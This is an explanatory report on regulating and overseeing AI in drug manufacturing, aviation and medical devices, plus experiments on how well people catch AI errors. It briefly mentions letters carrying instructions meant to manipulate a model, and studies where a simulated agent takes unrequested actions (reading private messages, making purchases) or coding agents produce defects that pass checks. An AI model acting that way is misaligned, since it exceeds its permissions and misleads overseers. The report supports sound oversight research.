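Drug factories in the EU follow a guide to good manufacturing practice. According to European Pharmaceutical Review, its annex on computer systems was last substantially updated in 2011 and was not written with machine learning in mind. The European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*, which closed in October 2025, included a proposed Annex 22 on AI. The annex was still a draft in October 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026). The European Medicines Agency (EMA) aims to send the Commission a final text in the last quarter of 2026, but Scilife reports no confirmed adoption date.

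The draft covers AI in critical uses, which directly affect patient safety, product quality or the reliability of data. Suppose a manufacturer plans to use a camera and an AI model instead of people to check vials of an injectable drug for cracks and glass particles. Before testing, an expert in the process has to describe the intended use in detail, including the full range of vials the model will check, both common and rare defects, and differences between production lines.

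The expert also has to set the acceptance criteria before testing starts, and the model must perform at least as well as the process it replaces. If the factory doesn't know how good its human inspectors are, it therefore has to measure that first. Many organisations outside the drug industry would struggle with this rule, because they have never counted their staff's errors.

A good average score can hide poor performance on one type of defect. Suppose inspectors find 85% of each type, while the model finds 95% of cracks but only 60% of glass particles. On a test with nine cracked vials for every vial with particles, the model would score 91.5%. It would beat the inspectors overall but miss 40% of the vials with glass particles, compared with their 15%. Under the draft, factories should therefore divide the test data into relevant groups, and may set different criteria for each.

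The test data must also be independent. The factory can't test the model on vials used to train it, and developers should not have access to the test set. If a small factory cannot keep developers away from the test data, a developer may open it only together with a colleague who did not work on the model. Experts or laboratory tests must confirm the labels, because the factory can't show that the model is better than the inspectors if the inspectors' mistakes are counted as right answers.

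The draft suggests that the model return "undecided" when its confidence is low. A person can then inspect the vial. The factory would also have to watch for falling performance and for vials unlike those in the test. After any change to the model, the process or the product, the factory would have to retest the model or justify not doing so.

The draft lets a factory test a model less thoroughly if an operator makes the final decision (a "human in the loop"). The factory must then define the operator's responsibility, train and monitor the operator as it would for any manual process, and keep records of the decisions. For a critical process, the operator may have to check every output.

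Drug manufacturers already have a way to get that evidence. Annex 1 of the same guide, which covers sterile products, requires people who inspect vials by eye to qualify at least once a year on samples with known defects, which are a form of seeded case. The test must take into account difficult conditions such as fatigue and the speed of the line. Annex 1 also calls for frequent breaks, which an insurer could give its claims reviewers immediately, without new technology.

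The most disputed part of Annex 22 is its limit on the kinds of AI a factory can use. In critical uses, the draft allows only models that do not learn during operation and always give the same output for the same input, which rules out large language models. Many replies to the consultation opposed a categorical ban and asked for rules based on risk, according to GMP Publishing's *European GMP Regulations*. The EMA is reassessing the exclusion and scheduled a workshop on the annex for 30 June and 1 July 2026, as GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reported.

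The critics have a point, since even if a model's output varies, a factory can run it many times on each test case and measure how often it is wrong. But a factory using a language model would also have to show that its tests cover whatever people may type into the model, and that the supplier has not changed the model since testing.

### Combining influence and consequence

In January 2025, the FDA published a separate draft framework for assessing the credibility of AI that produces evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The company first defines the question the model will help answer and the model's exact role. It then rates the risk by combining model influence (how much the answer depends on the model compared with other evidence) and decision consequence (how bad a wrong decision would be). The higher the risk, the stronger the evidence the company needs.

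In one of the FDA's examples, an AI system checks from images that each vial holds the right amount of drug. A wrong amount could harm a patient, so the consequence is serious. But if the factory also measures samples from every batch before release, the model has less influence and the risk is lower. The risk is higher in another example, where a model predicts which patients can safely go home after taking a drug with a life-threatening side effect. If doctors rely on the prediction alone, no other check will catch a mistake in time.

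If the model is not credible enough, the company can reduce the model's influence by adding other evidence, test it more rigorously, add safeguards, change the model, or narrow or abandon the use. The company does the assessment, and the FDA judges that assessment when it reviews the drug. The agency recommends that companies contact it early to agree on what evidence they need, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s New AI Guidance Highlights Risks of Technology, Urges Early Sponsor Engagement*.

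An organisation can use the framework to test whether a reviewer at a checkpoint lowers the risk. If the benefits officer has no evidence beyond the tool's recommendation, the organisation should rate the tool as if there were no reviewer.

### Aviation: levels of authority

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI by how it shares authority with people. Its March 2024 concept paper describes three main levels, each with two parts.

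- At Level 1A, the AI gathers and displays information, such as the weather at nearby airports.
- At Level 1B, it recommends an airport, and the pilot decides.
- At Level 2A, the pilot chooses an airport and the AI carries out agreed steps, such as entering the new route. The pilot can take over at any time.
- At Level 2B, the AI and the pilot work together more freely. The AI may make some decisions itself and suggest a new plan when the weather changes.
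- At Level 3A, the AI decides and acts, and involves a person only when it raises an alert.
- At Level 3B, it acts without human supervision.

The maker has to provide more evidence about how people work with the AI as the AI's authority increases. For a display at Level 1A, the maker can largely rely on existing rules for cockpit design, which require that pilots can read and understand it under pressure. A recommendation at Level 1B also needs an explanation that the crew can use in the time available. At Level 2A, the maker has to show that pilots can follow what the AI is doing and take over. At Level 2B, the maker also has to show that the pilot and the AI understand the situation in the same way and can resolve misunderstandings, such as when the AI mishears a spoken instruction. The concept paper does not give detailed guidance for Level 3.

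Aircraft makers usually gather this kind of evidence by having pilots fly realistic scenarios in a simulator, including equipment failures. This tests the pilot and the system together, which neither the Fibresolve study nor a camera test in a drug factory does.

The maker proposes a level for its system and has to justify it. EASA has to approve the design, although an approved design organisation can approve minor changes itself. Moving from recommending an airport to flying towards it would almost certainly be a major change, and a year of good recommendations would not be enough to authorise it. This is stricter than the bank's practice of moving from a human in the loop to a human on the loop after 1,000 payments without an error. The stricter rule makes sense because good recommendations show little about whether a pilot would notice in time that the aircraft was heading for the wrong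 airport.

Once an aircraft is in service, airlines and manufacturers have to report safety incidents. If EASA finds an unsafe condition, it can issue a directive that requires a repair, restricts how airlines use the aircraft or grounds it.

The levels measure how much authority an AI system has, so makers must separately assess how serious each failure would be. Even a Level 1A display could contribute to a crash if it showed the wrong runway. The levels are still guidance, but in November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on its first proposed rules for trustworthy AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which cover Levels 1 and 2.

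| | US medical devices | EU drug manufacturing | EU aviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status of the AI text | Final guidance, reissued in August 2025 | Draft in October 2026 | Guidance from 2024, rules proposed in November 2025 |
| Who authorises the next stage | The FDA approves the plan, and the maker then makes the planned changes | The factory's experts and quality staff, subject to inspection | EASA, except for minor changes by approved design organisations |
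| Main evidence | Comparison with the original and latest versions | Independent test showing results at least as good as the old process | Safety assessment and trials with pilots |
| What sends the system back | A missed criterion or a change outside the plan | Worse performance, unfamiliar inputs or a changed process | An unsafe condition or a major change |
| Evidence about the person | Sometimes, depending on the change | Training and monitoring of operators where they make up for less testing | Required, and greater at higher levels |

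### What an organisation can borrow

Like the public-sector rules, these texts do not measure how much harm they prevent, but the simple logic behind several of their methods applies elsewhere.

The invented insurer uses a language model to read customers' letters and recommend whether to pay. The supplier releases a new version every month. The insurer can write its own change plan, which allows a new version of the same model to do the same job with the same permissions. If the model is to answer customers directly or look up their medical records, the plan no longer applies and the use goes back to risk triage.

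For each update, the insurer runs the original version, the current one and the new one on a set of past claims that the project team has never seen. It sets separate criteria for payments, refusals and letters in poor English, and uses the claims department's error rate as the minimum standard. If the new version misses any criterion, the insurer keeps the current one.

This method is less reliable for monthly updates than for yearly ones. If all 12 updates in a year should fail, and the test has a 5% chance of wrongly passing each one, the chance that at least one passes is 46%. The test set also becomes less useful with reuse, because staff who see which claims the model got wrong will adjust its instructions until it gets those claims right. The insurer should regularly replace part of the set and withhold the results for individual claims from the people who write the instructions.

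For generative AI in medicine, the FDA would want evidence about the final configured device, not only the general-purpose model inside it, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. The insurer should also test the model, its configuration and its reviewers together, because a supplier's test scores are weak evidence of how the model performs with the insurer's instructions and policy documents, or of how well a reviewer catches its mistakes. After a major update, the insurer should make new seeded cases from the new version's errors. A better model may make fewer mistakes but explain them more convincingly, so reviewers who caught 70% of the old mistakes may catch only half of the new ones.

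### Where the analogy fails

A vial inspection system does one job, and an expert can list most of the defects it will meet, whereas a customer's letter to an insurer can contain anything, including a joke, a threat to sue, a photograph or an instruction meant to manipulate the model. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists open-ended inputs and different answers to similar questions among the features that set generative AI apart. No fixed test set can cover every possible input and answer. The insurer can make the task more stable by having the model fill in a short form with the date, the loss and the amount claimed, which is far easier to test than free text.

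The insurer also has less control over changes. Fibresolve's maker owned the first version, so it could keep it as a fallback. The insurer can stay on the old version only until the supplier withdraws it. If the new version fails testing after that, the insurer must choose between a worse model, another supplier and its own staff. It should negotiate for advance notice and a period in which both versions run, and keep enough trained people to handle the serious claims without AI. Some suppliers may refuse a small customer these terms, in which case the customer would do better to limit the model to work that can wait.

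A change plan also works only if someone can foresee the changes. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, which examines a proposal to bring change control plans into EU device law, points out that makers of innovative AI often cannot do this when they apply. It is harder still for a company that buys its model from someone else. The insurer can plan for a new version but cannot describe in advance what will be different about it, so its plan has to concentrate on the tests.

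Airlines and device makers also have to report serious incidents, so a regulator can connect rare failures at several companies. Most office uses of AI have no such system. If a model makes a certain dangerous error once in 100,000 claims, the insurer, with 10,000 claims a day, will see it about every ten days on average. A firm with 100 claims a day would see it about every 1,000 days, and might never learn that others had found the same fault. Small firms have more to gain from sharing incidents through a trade association or their supplier than from another internal test.

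Pilots also hold licences, and those at EU airlines normally have to pass a check every six months, whereas claims reviewers may have had an hour of training. An organisation can copy the regular check, but not the years of training behind it or a pilot's power to refuse to fly. EASA already knows what pilots have learned, so it can reasonably ask whether they understand an AI's explanation. An insurer has to find out what skills its reviewers have before it can design a checkpoint around them.

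Regulators have not settled how to handle general-purpose models. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and asked for comments by 19 October. The FDA says the paper is neither guidance nor a proposal to change policy. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI guidance is among the agency's priorities for fiscal year 2027. MedTech Dive found that no medical device on the market yet uses generative AI in a regulated way, so the FDA has no such products to learn from.

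Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* explains one idea in the paper, which is to assess a device's competence somewhat as medical schools assess doctors, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use. For a system that does many tasks, this is more suitable than a single accuracy score. But suppliers can replace a model, so a pass should apply only to the version that was tested.

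The paper also covers device makers that build on another company's model. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that the supplier could give the FDA a confidential file about the model, but the file would not authorise any use of the model, and the device maker would still have to show that its product was safe and effective. Katten adds that monitoring may have to cover the underlying model as well as the maker's own. The insurer is in a similar position but has even less information, because its supplier has no regulator to send a file to.

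According to Digital Health Insights, the FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before approval in exchange for stronger monitoring afterwards. That trade-off could work for the insurer's AUD 250 food claims, where it can find a mistake in next week's audit and pay the customer what it owes. It would be a poor way to approve surgery, because the delay before anyone looks at the monitoring data may harm a patient.

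## What controlled experiments show about people checking AI

Most regulatory tests, apart from aviation's simulator trials, measure the AI and not the person who checks it. Experiments can measure the person because the researchers know which AI outputs are wrong, often having planted the errors themselves. They can count how many errors people catch and how many correct outputs people change to wrong ones. Whether a review is worth doing depends largely on these two rates.

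### People with AI compared with either alone

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), where a standard deviation is a measure of how widely scores vary. However, they did worse, by 0.23 standard deviations, than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

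In more than 95% of these combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as at a checkpoint. The combination outperformed both the person and the AI alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI to begin with, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

In one experiment, the AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People spotting fake reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so the pair did worse than the AI alone. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This supports Green's objection to asking staff to correct an algorithm that predicts better than they do.

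Average accuracy doesn't fully measure how well a checkpoint works, though, because it usually counts every mistake equally. A reviewer who wrongly overturns three correct £50 refunds and stops one wrongful refusal of £10,000 lowers the accuracy score but does more good than harm.

Combinations lost 0.27 on tasks where people chose between fixed options and gained 0.19 on tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image, although that gain could be due to chance. An insurer might therefore get more from a reviewer who edits the AI's letters than from one who only approves or rejects its decisions, but the pooled experiments did not test this directly.

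Later work in medicine suggests the same. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a synthesis by Wang and colleagues in which clinicians using language models did better on average than clinicians alone on several measures of diagnosis. The effects varied widely, and Wang and colleagues found a substantial risk that weak studies and selective publication had distorted the results. In the individual trials that *AI Consilium* describes, doctors with AI did not reliably outperform the AI alone.

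### Reviewers who do not see the error as an error

The Joint Research Centre's experiment on hiring and lending tested whether oversight corrects discrimination. About 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany received recommendations from either a fair AI system or a discriminatory one. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report that the professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases, whichever system it came from. The fair system reduced gender bias in the final decisions but not bias by nationality. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

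These professionals were not rubber-stamping. They turned down 45% of the advice, a rate that would look healthy in a monthly report.

Researchers at the University of Washington found a similar pattern in hiring. Participants chose three of five candidates to interview, first without AI and then with neutral, moderately biased or severely biased suggestions. The researchers simulated the AI so they could control its bias. Participants' choices mirrored the bias in the suggestions, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*.

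An organisation can look for such bias by comparing decisions between groups of similar applicants, before and after review. If the gap is just as wide after review, the reviewers are not correcting it.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

In the experiment with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms, the first ten AI suggestions were all correct, which gave readers a reason to trust them. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that inexperienced readers rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did better with wrong suggestions, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

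*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnosis task in which 223 health professionals were less accurate with incorrect AI advice than without AI.

Language models have the same effect. In a randomised trial in 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. The researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations offered to half the physicians. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group offered error-free advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the loss came entirely from the three wrong recommendations, it averaged about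 28 points on those cases. Both groups had access to AI, so the trial cannot show whether the misled physicians would have done better without it.

References can make a wrong answer harder to reject. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered questions alone, then answered again after seeing an AI's answer and its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

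When the physician was right and the AI was wrong, physicians who thought none of the AI's sources supported its answer kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought at least one source supported it kept their own in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and physicians already inclined to agree with the AI may have read its sources generously. Still, a link to a policy clause does not protect against a wrong AI decision unless the reviewer checks that the clause supports it.

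### People who approve an agent's work

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks participants had given it. The other seven, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond those tasks.

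One group approved or refused each action. In another group, an AI model let some actions through and referred the rest to the person. The last group set a standing rule (allow, ask or never) for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| How people controlled the agent | Unrequested actions blocked | Approval requests per person | Time per person |
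|---|---|---|---|
| Approving every action | 60% | 18 | 142 seconds |
| AI model screens actions first | 54% | 10 | 120 seconds |
| Standing rules | 40% | 11 | 129 seconds, including setting the rules |

After adjustment, standing rules blocked 20 percentage points less than requiring approval for every action (95% interval 8 to 32). People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most decisions until later. They then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions that reached them. Yan recruited some people directly into this group after the random assignment, so the comparison is slightly less reliable.

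The screening model referred all seven unrequested actions to participants, who still approved 46% of them. Referring a doubtful action to a person therefore does not ensure that it is stopped. Telling people plainly that the user had not asked for the action might help, although the experiment did not test this. Some approvals may also reflect what people wanted. Among participants who judged every action, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 35% let it read private messages.

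People who know the subject also miss errors in finished work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 Python programmers a coding agent that sometimes produced a hidden defect. The defective code still passed its automatic checks, but the researchers warned participants in the instructions that those checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. When they missed it and rated their confidence that the code met every requirement, they chose four or five out of five 79% of the time.

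Python beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

A visible failure may make people more careful, but only briefly. Programmers caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the agent's code had visibly failed in the task just before, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Across all tasks, they did no better after seeing a visible failure than before, so the brief improvement needs to be confirmed with more people.

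Better displays can raise confidence more than accuracy. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, built a screen that listed a web-browsing agent's assumptions and marked which requirements it had met. Twelve employees of a technology company used the old and new screens to judge the agent's answers, half of which were wrong. Accuracy was 73% with the old screen and 77% with the new one, too small a difference to mean much with 12 people. They found errors about 40 seconds faster with the new screen. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new screen, compared with 3.6 with the old one. The green ticks may have contributed, since they appeared whenever the agent classed a requirement as met, even if it wasn't.

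### Why people miss rare errors

In these experiments, half of the web agent's answers, seven of the assistant's 18 actions and three of the six ChatGPT recommendations were wrong. Errors at work are usually much rarer, which makes each one easier to miss, a pattern psychologists call the low-prevalence effect.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, cite experiments in which people's miss rate rose from 10% to 30–40% just because targets became less frequent. In a simulated baggage search described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, misses quadrupled when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. Trained radiologists and airport screeners also miss more targets when targets are rare.

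When people expect to find nothing, they demand stronger evidence before they report a target, and they may give up searching sooner. Most of the change comes from this shift in judgement, not from being less able to tell targets from other objects. Teaching reviewers what errors look like may therefore not be enough. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) puts more weight on attention, based on an experiment in which 60 people searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of images. If this is right, breaks and varied work should help more than reminders to look for errors.

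For the invented insurer, this makes an easy test misleading. Suppose its reviewers catch 90% of errors in a training exercise where half the decisions are wrong. If the share of errors they miss is four times as high in daily work, they catch 60%, and each serious review is worth £139 instead of £259.

Feedback can strengthen the effect, because a reviewer who hears after every case that there was no error learns how rare errors are. In several experiments that Caruso and colleagues review, the bias towards finding nothing appeared only when people received such feedback.

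### What airports learn from false threats

Airports deal with this problem through threat image projection, software that adds fictional threats to the X-ray images of about 1–4% of passengers' bags. The EDPS recommends this form of seeded cases as a model. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below the standard must do more training.

The practice measures screeners' performance, but it may also help them find more real threats. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested this with 102 students who searched for a T among Ls. A T appeared on only 10% of 250 ordinary screens. When the researchers added 50 screens with known targets and feedback, students found more of the Ts on the ordinary screens. False alarms stayed below 2.2%.

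In a second experiment, students searched for both Ts and Os, and the benefit depended on how often the added screens contained the same letter. Eye tracking suggested that the extra targets drew students' attention towards similar shapes rather than making them search more of the screen. If an insurer seeds only wrong dates, its reviewers may therefore learn to find wrong dates but still miss misread exclusions. The seeded errors need to cover the kinds of mistake the AI makes, including new ones.

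Projected threats also have to look real. Screeners who rated a representative sample saw visual flaws in 24% of the images, and anyone who learns to spot such flaws will score better on the test than on real bags. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends a large, representative image library for judging individual screeners, with results pooled over enough cases for statistical analysis.

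If seeding improves performance, the measured catch rate applies only while seeding continues. An organisation that seeds cases for a month, gets a good result and stops may then have a lower catch rate without knowing it.

### Which remedies help, and what they cost

Asking reviewers to judge a case before they see the AI's answer is a popular remedy. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested 70 US clinicians to compare this approach with showing the AI's answer first. Those who judged first scored 82% after seeing the AI's answer, and those who saw it first scored 85%, a difference that could be due to chance. Clinicians without AI scored 75%.

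The AI scored 87% alone, so the clinicians had few wrong answers to reject, and judging first might help more with a weaker AI. The AI also tended to repeat the clinicians' diagnoses. In a sample of cases where the clinician went first, its output contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% where the AI went first. Hiding a reviewer's opinion from the AI would therefore make its second opinion more independent.

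Explanations do not reliably improve people's decisions when they work with AI. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence scores significantly changed how well people and AI performed together. In a study by Jabbour and colleagues, cited by *AI Consilium*, visual explanations did not remove the harm from systematically biased advice. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine report that people did not learn to ignore poor advice over several rounds, even when told how the algorithm worked.

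The most favourable result comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), in which 101 US radiologists each assessed 20 cases. Those who saw the AI's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only its diagnosis. However, the AI was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% against 75%). On cases where the format did not change whether the AI was right, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant.

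Listing five possible diagnoses made radiologists more likely to follow the AI when its diagnosis and explanation were both wrong. They followed its first choice 80% of the time with the list, compared with about 30% with the other two formats. The AI got only four to seven cases wrong, depending on the format, so the exact figures are uncertain.

A confidence signal may work better if it comes from outside the model. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with ChatGPT-5.1's advice, which was deliberately wrong in three. Half of them also saw the model's usual accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three other language models. That half scored 7.6 points higher than the other (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested both additions together, so either could be responsible.

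The evidence on training is weaker. All 44 physicians in the Pakistan trial had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output, but wrong advice still misled them. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat. The mammogram and coding experiments suggest that knowing the subject protects people more than knowing AI tools.

Incentives can help people find rare targets. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* compared equal and unequal rewards for different targets and reported that people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards were unequal. How often a target appeared still had more influence than its reward.

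CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for research on airport security, describes a study in which working screeners' hit rate began to fall after ten minutes when workload was high. EU rules limit a spell of X-ray screening to 20 minutes, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about performance over longer spells.

Adding a second reviewer does not reliably help. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies for missing rare targets, and having two people search together was among those that failed. Only one worked, a burst of frequent targets with feedback, and it also caused more false alarms. Becker and colleagues call the wider evidence on double reading inconclusive.

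Voting can even increase the share of errors that reviewers miss. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that pooled judgements usually contained fewer errors than individual ones, but in one condition where targets were rare and individuals missed more than half of them, adding judgements raised the miss rate. If three independent reviewers each miss 60% of errors, a majority vote misses 65%, but if each misses 30%, the vote misses 22%.

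| Remedy | Measured effect | Cost or drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the AI | 82%, against 85% when the AI went first; no significant difference | About one more minute per case, also not significant |
| Explanations | No significant effect across many experiments; up to 12 points over no AI in one | More to read; lists made wrong advice more persuasive |
| Confidence signals | No significant effect across many experiments; 7.6 points combined with an accuracy reminder | Three extra models to run in that trial |
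| Training in AI | Did not prevent a 14-point loss; no untrained group for comparison | 20 hours per person |
| Unequal rewards | Better detection of rare targets | Reviewers may neglect errors with lower rewards |
| Lower workload | Hit rate fell after ten minutes under high workload | More staff or more rotation |
| Second reviewer | Inconsistent | Roughly double the staff time |
| Seeded cases with feedback | Better detection of similar errors | Preparation, review time and sometimes more false alarms |

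The effects in the table come from different tasks, so they cannot be ranked against each other. An organisation that already needs seeded cases to measure its catch rate has good reason to start with them, because they may also improve checking somewhat.

### How far the results carry over

Wrong advice misled professionals reading mammograms, diagnosing written cases and choosing job candidates. Some programmers and some people checking a web agent were highly confident even when they missed an error. These findings are likely to apply to people checking claims or benefits decisions too. The low-prevalence effect, in which people miss more targets when targets are rare, is very well established, but mostly for visual search. Checking a claim against a policy is a different task, so an insurer should measure the effect there before relying on a figure from baggage screening.

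The size of an effect carries over less well to real work. Most sessions lasted about an hour or less, and the people supervising Yan's assistant spent about two minutes on it on average. Nobody lost money or became ill because of a missed error, so participants may have taken less care than they would at work. They may also have taken more, because they knew researchers were watching. Studies that use written cases also don't directly measure whether patients fare better.

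High error rates can bias the results in either direction. Frequent errors may keep people alert, which would make the measured catch rate too high. But participants who expect an ordinary commercial product have no reason to suspect that half its answers are wrong, so their trust may be more reasonable than it looks.

Many of the models tested are also old. The pooled experiments end in mid-2023, and several of the medical trials used versions of GPT-4. Newer models make fewer mistakes on many tasks, so reviewers will see errors less often, and the remaining errors may be harder to spot. The AI will also outperform its reviewers on more tasks, and Vaccaro and colleagues found that adding a person lowered performance on such tasks.

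### Acceptance criteria for reviewers

Programmers fixed 39% of hidden defects, and people who judged every action blocked 60% of the unrequested ones, so an organisation with no measurements of its own should not assume that reviewers catch nearly everything. The insurer could require a catch rate of at least 50% for each important type of error, with the lower end of the 95% interval above 25%, the rate at which serious reviews stop paying for themselves.

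It also needs a limit on wrong overrides. In Yan's experiment, the people who had to approve or refuse every action refused about 6% of the necessary ones. If the insurer's reviewers had the same catch rate and wrong-refusal rate, each serious review would lose about £333, because correct decisions greatly outnumber errors. A limit of 2% would keep the reviews worthwhile even if reviewers caught only half of the errors. For an AI agent, the equivalent is to measure both the share of unauthorised actions that people block and the share of necessary actions they allow.

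Gaube and colleagues reserve their highest level of oversight for cases where a person and an AI perform better together than either does alone. To test this, the insurer can have one group of reviewers decide a set of past claims without AI and another group decide the same claims with it, then compare both groups' decisions with those the AI makes alone. It should weigh each mistake by the harm it would cause. If the AI alone would cause the least harm, the insurer should change the reviewer's task or review fewer claims, unless it needs a person for legal or other reasons.

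Reviewers' confidence should not count towards passing. Review time is useful as a warning, especially when someone reviews much faster than their own average. The insurer should also compare catch rates early and late in a shift, and shorten the shift if the later rate falls below the minimum.

These results take time to collect. Seeding 2% of the 500 serious claims, a rate within the airports' range, gives ten seeded cases a day. The team would reach 100 cases in two working weeks, but each of the eight reviewers would need about four months to reach that number. The insurer can therefore approve or reject the checkpoint fairly soon, but it should not judge individual reviewers on the first month's results.

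## What clinical trials show about introducing AI in stages

Seeded cases can show whether reviewers catch errors, but not whether patients or customers end up better off. To find that out, medical researchers introduce AI in stages and follow what happens to patients. In *Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine*, Park, Jackson and colleagues (2020) proposed studying AI in phases like those used for new drugs. The usual sequence now has five steps.

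| Stage | What happens | What it can newly reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Past data | The model analyses old cases with known outcomes | Whether it can tell sick patients from healthy ones |
| Silent trial | It runs on live cases, but clinicians do not see its output | Whether it still works with today's patients and equipment |
| Small supervised use | A few clinicians use it under close observation | How people respond to it, and what gets in their way |
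| Randomised comparison | Chance decides which patients or clinicians get the AI | Whether it changes care or outcomes |
| Wider use with monitoring | The organisation extends it and keeps measuring | Rare harms, gradual decline and differences between sites |

### What a silent trial can catch

A model can do well on past data and fail on live cases. *The silent trial* describes a model that predicts whether an infant's swollen kidney has a blockage. On past data it scored 0.90 on a common measure of accuracy, the area under the curve (AUC). Given one infant with a blockage and one without, it would assign the first a higher risk 90% of the time. On live cases in the silent trial it scored 0.50, which is no better than chance.

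The researchers found that the new patients differed in age and in which kidney had the blockage, and that the format of the images had changed. After they corrected for this, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on two more sets of live cases. Clinicians never saw the early predictions, so the failure could not affect any infant's treatment. An insurer could have the same problem if it tested a model on scanned letters and customers then started sending photographs.

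A silent trial cannot measure a catch rate, because nobody reviews the output. *High Time for Pathology AI* makes a similar point about time savings. Silent use can test a tool's accuracy, speed and reliability on incoming cases, but cannot directly show that the tool reduces anyone's workload.

Researchers also have no agreed way to run these trials. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that a worldwide review found huge variation in methods and measures. An organisation whose supplier says a product "passed a silent trial" should therefore ask how many cases the trial covered, how long it ran and who decided which answers were correct.

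Hospitals sometimes skip this stage. Hundreds of them in the United States used the Epic Sepsis Model, which predicts a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, researchers then tested it on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.63. The model missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct.

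Clinicians had not recognised how poor the model's predictions were because they saw only one alert at a time. The hospital could have found the problem by recording the predictions for a few months without showing them to clinicians, then comparing them with the final diagnoses. The evaluation covered one hospital network and did not measure how many patients were harmed.

### The first live cases

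DECIDE-AI is a guideline for reporting early studies in which clinicians first use an AI on real patients. According to *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, 151 experts and 20 stakeholder groups helped develop it, and it focuses on clinical usefulness, safety, human factors and preparation for larger trials.

*AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* reproduces the checklist, which has 17 items specific to AI. Researchers have to describe current practice, the people who will use the system and how it will fit into their work. A bank or benefits agency could use these items almost unchanged to report on its own pilot. They would expose reports that give the AI's accuracy but hardly mention the staff, which is a common gap. But the guideline covers only what to report, and a well-reported pilot can still be too small to detect harm.

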